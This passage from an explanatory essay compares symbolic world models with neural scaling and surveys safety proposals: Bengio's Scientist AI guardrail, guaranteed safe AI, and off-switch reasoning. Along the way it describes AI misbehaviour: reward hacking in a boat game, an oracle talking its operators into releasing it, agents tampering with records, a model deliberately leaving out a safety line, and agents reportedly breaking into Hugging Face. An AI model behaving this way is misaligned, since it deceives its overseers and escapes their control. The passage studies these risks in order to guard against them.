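Both systems are now far behind. Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest four teams scored above 85 per cent on the private puzzles, and the winner scored 91.25 per cent. He attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning as well as to systems that adapt during the test, so the gains didn't come from neural networks alone.

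AlexNot might not stay cheap if it were extended to catch up with the systems ahead of it. If a program can use 100 operations, there are a million possible programs with three steps and a trillion with six. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine several rules, so the harder ones need longer programs. Good pattern-matchers can greatly reduce the search, but people have to design them.

Neural systems can also be cheap. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of the older, easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) presents a network with 76,000 parameters that learns only from the puzzle it is solving, and it solves 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Explicit models are therefore not the only systems that can learn from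 very little data.

Prices per puzzle also leave out different things. The transformer's developer objects that such figures exclude the cost of pretraining a language model. NVIDIA explains that NVARC's team generated synthetic puzzles beforehand with larger models, and the $0.20 price doesn't cover that work. AlexNot's fraction of a cent doesn't include the time its two designers spent deciding which patterns it should look for.

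### Has the explicit path had a fair trial?

Supporters of explicit models can point out that their approach has received far less money. At its 2024 rate, OpenAI spent as much on research computation in about two weeks as Cyc spent in four decades. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for symbolic world models, says his campaign often met with "exceptional hostility" (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

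Current hardware also favours neural networks. Graphics processors are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this kind of advantage a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better. ProbComp argues that deep learning platforms don't support the mixture of sampling, search and program-writing that its methods need. It also says that experimental chips designed at MIT could run probabilistic programs on between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the power. Only large working systems could show where in that very wide range the real figure lies.

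Neural networks attracted billions of dollars after they had produced results. The network that transformed computer vision in 2012 was trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Explicit methods had been funded too. In the 1980s companies sold computers designed for Lisp, the main language of symbolic AI, and Japan's government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its Fifth Generation project, which built parallel machines for logic programs. Neither led to general AI. The American agency DARPA funded probabilistic programming from 2013, when neural networks were already pulling ahead.

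This reply is convincing about hand-written rules and logic, which had ample funding and specialized machines. It doesn't settle the case for probabilistic programs that a language model writes for each situation. Language models have been able to write useful code for only about five years, and this approach couldn't have competed with scaling from the start because it depends on the language models that scaling produced.

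A larger trial would be cheap by the industry's standards. Two teams could start from the same language model with $50 million each, which is one per cent of what OpenAI spent on research computation in 2024 and a quarter of Cyc's lifetime budget. One team would spend the money on further training, and the other on modelling tools, faster inference and the people to build them. Each team's spending would include designers' salaries as well as computation. Both teams' systems would then attempt the same unfamiliar tasks.

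## Do explicit models make AI safer?

A trial like that would show which approach performs better, but some researchers also want explicit models because they expect them to make powerful AI easier to control. For example, if an AI agent running a chemical plant proposes to heat a tank faster and plans with a readable program, an engineer can check how the program calculates the pressure and fix a mistake before anyone turns up the heat. If the program gives probabilities, the agent can stop and call the engineer whenever the chance of an explosion is too high. And if the agent's goal is in a separate file, the engineer can change it without touching the program's description of the plant. WorldCoder already kept rules and rewards in separate functions.

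Each of these advantages depends on a condition that may not hold. Reading a system's model is informative only if the system acts on that model. A planner that runs the program does, but nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra acted on the shorthand notes it wrote during its games. Probabilities make a system cautious about a danger only if the program includes the cause of that danger. Specifying the right goal is just as hard when the goal is kept in a separate file, although the file makes the goal easier to find.

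### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to take the separation further and build an AI that has knowledge but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this Scientist AI and argues that an agent must have intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world to be dangerous. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would only answer questions, giving probabilities, and keep no memory from one question to the next. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the risk of another AI's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

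The system would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that explain the data, written as readable statements about causes and effects. Each theory's weight depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is, with every extra bit of length halving its prior probability. The inference machine answers a question by taking the weighted average of the theories' predictions. Since nobody can list every theory, a neural network learns to approximate this average.

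Bengio and colleagues illustrate the division between world model and inference with Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu blame some failures of language models on using one network for both jobs. Scientist AI would also depend on scaling, because a separate inference network could train on as many examples as the world model can generate, and so could keep improving with more computation and no more real data.

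### Two theories about a gauge

At the plant, the gauge on the tank has shown the same low pressure for days. Either the gauge works and the pressure is low, or the gauge is stuck. Both theories fit the readings equally well, but the second takes two more bits to state, which makes it a quarter as probable. The agent now proposes to heat the tank.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of an explosion if true | Contribution to the average |
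|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge works | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| The gauge is stuck | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0600 |

If the plant accepts a risk of up to 1 per cent, a system that relies on the likelier theory will allow the heating, because that theory puts the risk at 0.1 per cent. A guardrail that uses the average, about 6 per cent, will block it. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training can easily settle on one theory, because adding another that fits the data equally well doesn't improve the network's fit. Planning makes this overconfidence more dangerous, because a planner searches for the action with the best predicted result and tends to find "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality.

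Averaging can still miss a real danger. If new evidence cuts the probability of a stuck gauge to 2 per cent, the average risk falls to 0.7 per cent and the guardrail allows the heating. But if the gauge is stuck, the chance of an explosion is still 30 per cent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee whose majority outvotes the one member with the correct theory. The paper suggests using the highest risk estimate from any theory that is still plausible. Its method keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. With α = 0.01, the method keeps the stuck-gauge theory and the guardrail blocks the heating.

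They also proved a guarantee for this method. The highest estimate on the list will never fall below the true risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

The candidates must therefore include the true theory. If its prior probability is one in a million and the plant's operators want 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.00000005. The candidates may then include so many far-fetched theories that hardly any action passes.

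A small simulation showed this trade-off. An agent had ten actions with unknown rewards, and any reward above a limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The 1,024 candidate theories always included the true one. With a very low α, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With a moderate α, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average. The acceptable risk per action also mattered a great deal. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10 per cent risk per action, because 25 such actions carry a 93 per cent risk of an explosion.

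### Learning from people without copying them

A predictor that learns from human text might pick up human goals. People lie, flatter and try to protect themselves, and a network that learns to continue their writing may learn to do the same. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two defenses. The first is to use software, before training, to turn most text into records of who claimed what. An advertisement would become "the manufacturer wrote that this drug works", and the system would have to estimate from all the evidence whether the drug works. Under the second defense, consequence invariance, training never rewards the system for what happens after people receive its answers, so it has no incentive to please users or to make a prediction that comes true because people believe it.

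Bengio and colleagues then derive a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

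The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are both small. The paper argues that they are, but measures neither. It argues that R is small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risk consistently across many questions. However, a single flaw in a network can cause many similar errors, so dangerous predictors may be more common than this argument suggests. It argues that C is small because training never rewards harm. The paper also lists requirements for the software that turns text into records of claims, but gives no complete algorithm.

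### LawZero in late 2026

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. By late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed theoretical papers and an experiment on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI. In the experiment, researchers interfered with how models with 8 to 32 billion parameters internally processed one sentence in a text, and the models could identify which sentence it was.

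LawZero now has the resources for larger trials. In July 2026, it announced that NVIDIA was donating computing capacity to train and evaluate the main components (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany together awarded it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

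The safety case is narrower than those plans. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) limits it to the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, which LawZero is already researching.

### Proving a limit on harm

In 2024 David Dalrymple and a group of co-authors that included Bengio, Tenenbaum and Zhi-Xuan proposed a more demanding standard, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

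1. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. For the plant, it would contain equations for heat and pressure.
2. A safety specification defines which states are unacceptable, for example a pressure above 10 bar.
3. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model. It might confirm a proof that the chance of exceeding 10 bar in any year is below one in a million.

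A proof covers every situation that the model allows, including those that nobody has tested. A powerful AI could design the plant's controller and look for the proof. Engineers wouldn't have to trust that AI, because a much simpler program could check each step of the proof, as proof checkers do in mathematics.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program directed by Dalrymple. The original plan was to develop mathematical languages for world models, build AI that could use them to produce proofs, and test the results in areas such as energy and transport. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues called it an open question whether and how anyone could carry out the wider research program. Engineers have long proved properties of narrow systems with well-understood physics, but a general AI acts in settings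 for which nobody has a comparable model.

### When an AI has a reason to ask

A specification such as "below 10 bar" is easy to write, but many tasks depend on what a particular person wants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues argue that an assistant should be uncertain about the person's preferences and treat the person's reactions as evidence of them. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others showed how this uncertainty can give the assistant a reason to let people stop it.

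Say a household robot is about to throw away some papers. If their owner wants them gone, this is worth 10 points to her, and if she needs them, it costs her 20. The robot puts the probability that she wants them gone at 0.8. Throwing them away is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, and leaving them is worth 0. If the robot asks first and she answers correctly, it gets the 10 points when she says yes and loses nothing when she says no, for an average of 8. In general, with U as the value of the action to the person,

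E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of asking, and the right side is the value of the robot's best choice without asking. The two sides are equal when no answer could change what the robot should do. If the robot is certain that she wants the papers gone, both sides are 10 and it gains nothing by asking.

The robot's reason to ask can disappear earlier if asking has a downside or people make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the robot does better by not asking once it is more than about 95 per cent sure. A robot that keeps learning about her may eventually become that sure. This is harmless if its confidence is justified, but its model of her may be wrong. The assistant that didn't allow for false beliefs became almost certain that the walker wanted the café, so it would have stopped asking when she needed it to ask.

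A broader set of hypotheses about people makes such false certainty less likely, though it can't rule it out. Designers could also add a rule that the system must accept a stop command, whatever it has concluded about the person's goals. The system would then defer because of the rule rather than its uncertainty.

### When the world differs from the model

A proof about the tank applies only to a model of it. If the real tank has a crack that the model leaves out, it can explode even though the proof is valid. Aguilar Martín's board game showed how easily a well-tested program can lack a rule that matters. LawZero's bound has the same limit, because Bengio and colleagues define harm using the best predictions that the available data allow. They treat whether the data reveal the relevant hazards as a separate question.

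One safeguard is to continually compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and hand control to a simple backup system when they diverge. This suits a chemical plant, where engineers know how to shut down safely. It is less suitable for an agent that sends e-mails or gives advice, because nobody may notice the harm for months. A proof about such an agent would also need a model of the people it deals with, which is likely to contain larger errors than the equations for heat and pressure.

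The specification can also fail to match what people care about. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that the data show whether harm occurred with the theory that they show only whether someone recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, no amount of data can tell the two theories apart. An agent that follows the second could tamper with the records and count this as success. The cautious guardrail keeps both theories on its list if α is low enough. It could then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering is harm under the first theory.

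### Models that nobody can read or trust

PoE-World's model of one old video game ran to thousands of lines of code. A model of an economy or a hospital might be too large for anyone to inspect, and then writing it in code would do little to help people understand it. Supporters can reply that people need to read only the parts that affect a particular decision, and that computers can check a long program for specific faults. Scientist AI's users could ask for a summary of the reasons for an answer, then for more detail on any step. But its inference machine is a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues concede that its fast, precise answers will generally remain uninterpretable.

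Another problem is that a program written by a language model may inherit the model's mistakes. Someone reading the code can spot a wrong line more easily than a missing one. When Codex translated the tug-of-war story, it left out the hint about teamwork, and nothing in the program would have alerted a reader. In a program for the chemical plant, the missing line could be the one about stuck gauges, and a language model with goals of its own might even leave it out on purpose.

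Tests against real observations catch some of these omissions. Engineers can also have several language models write rival programs and average their predictions, although programs written by models trained on similar text may have the same omissions. LawZero faces this problem in the near term, because its 2025 plan was to make the first guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. Its long-term plan is to train the system from scratch.

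### Better planning is more power

An accurate world model helps an agent achieve harmful goals as well as good ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask Scientist AI how to build a weapon. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what would achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check questions and answers for danger, but say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. A guardrail has to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so it can't stay small while agents get stronger.

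A system that only answers questions can still influence events. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns that an AI perfectly isolated except for its answers might persuade its operators to release it. In informal role-playing games, people playing the AI succeeded in this surprisingly often. The paper proposes restricting such an AI to a short list of answers that are probably safe. Answering with probabilities restricts Scientist AI in a similar way, but the written explanations that make it readable also give it more room to persuade.

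Separating knowledge from goals doesn't remove these dangers, though it leaves the choice of goals with whoever controls the system. This makes hidden aims of the AI's own less of a danger, but it doesn't protect against a person who gives the system harmful orders.

### Values from human text

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who heads the research organization Convergent Research, thinks today's language models may be safer than some of the alternatives. He told Transformer that models trained on a huge amount of human writing end up "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless", because they absorb roughly normal human values. A system that learns entirely from its own experience doesn't start with those values. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, agents learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing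 the race.

Bengio thinks the same human text is dangerous because it also teaches deception and self-preservation. He doesn't expect imitation to keep a system at human level either, because the system learns from millions of people and can run as millions of copies. The Korea Times reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, without authorization. Language-model agents learn from human text but also go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their misbehavior could equally support Bengio's worry or Marblestone's worry about learning from rewards.

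His argument applies most directly to companies such as Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, which wants to build a superintelligence that learns from experience without imitating human data. It is a weaker objection to Tenenbaum's programs, which describe how a situation works and have no goals that could be misaligned. A language model that writes those programs could also keep whatever good values it learned from human text.
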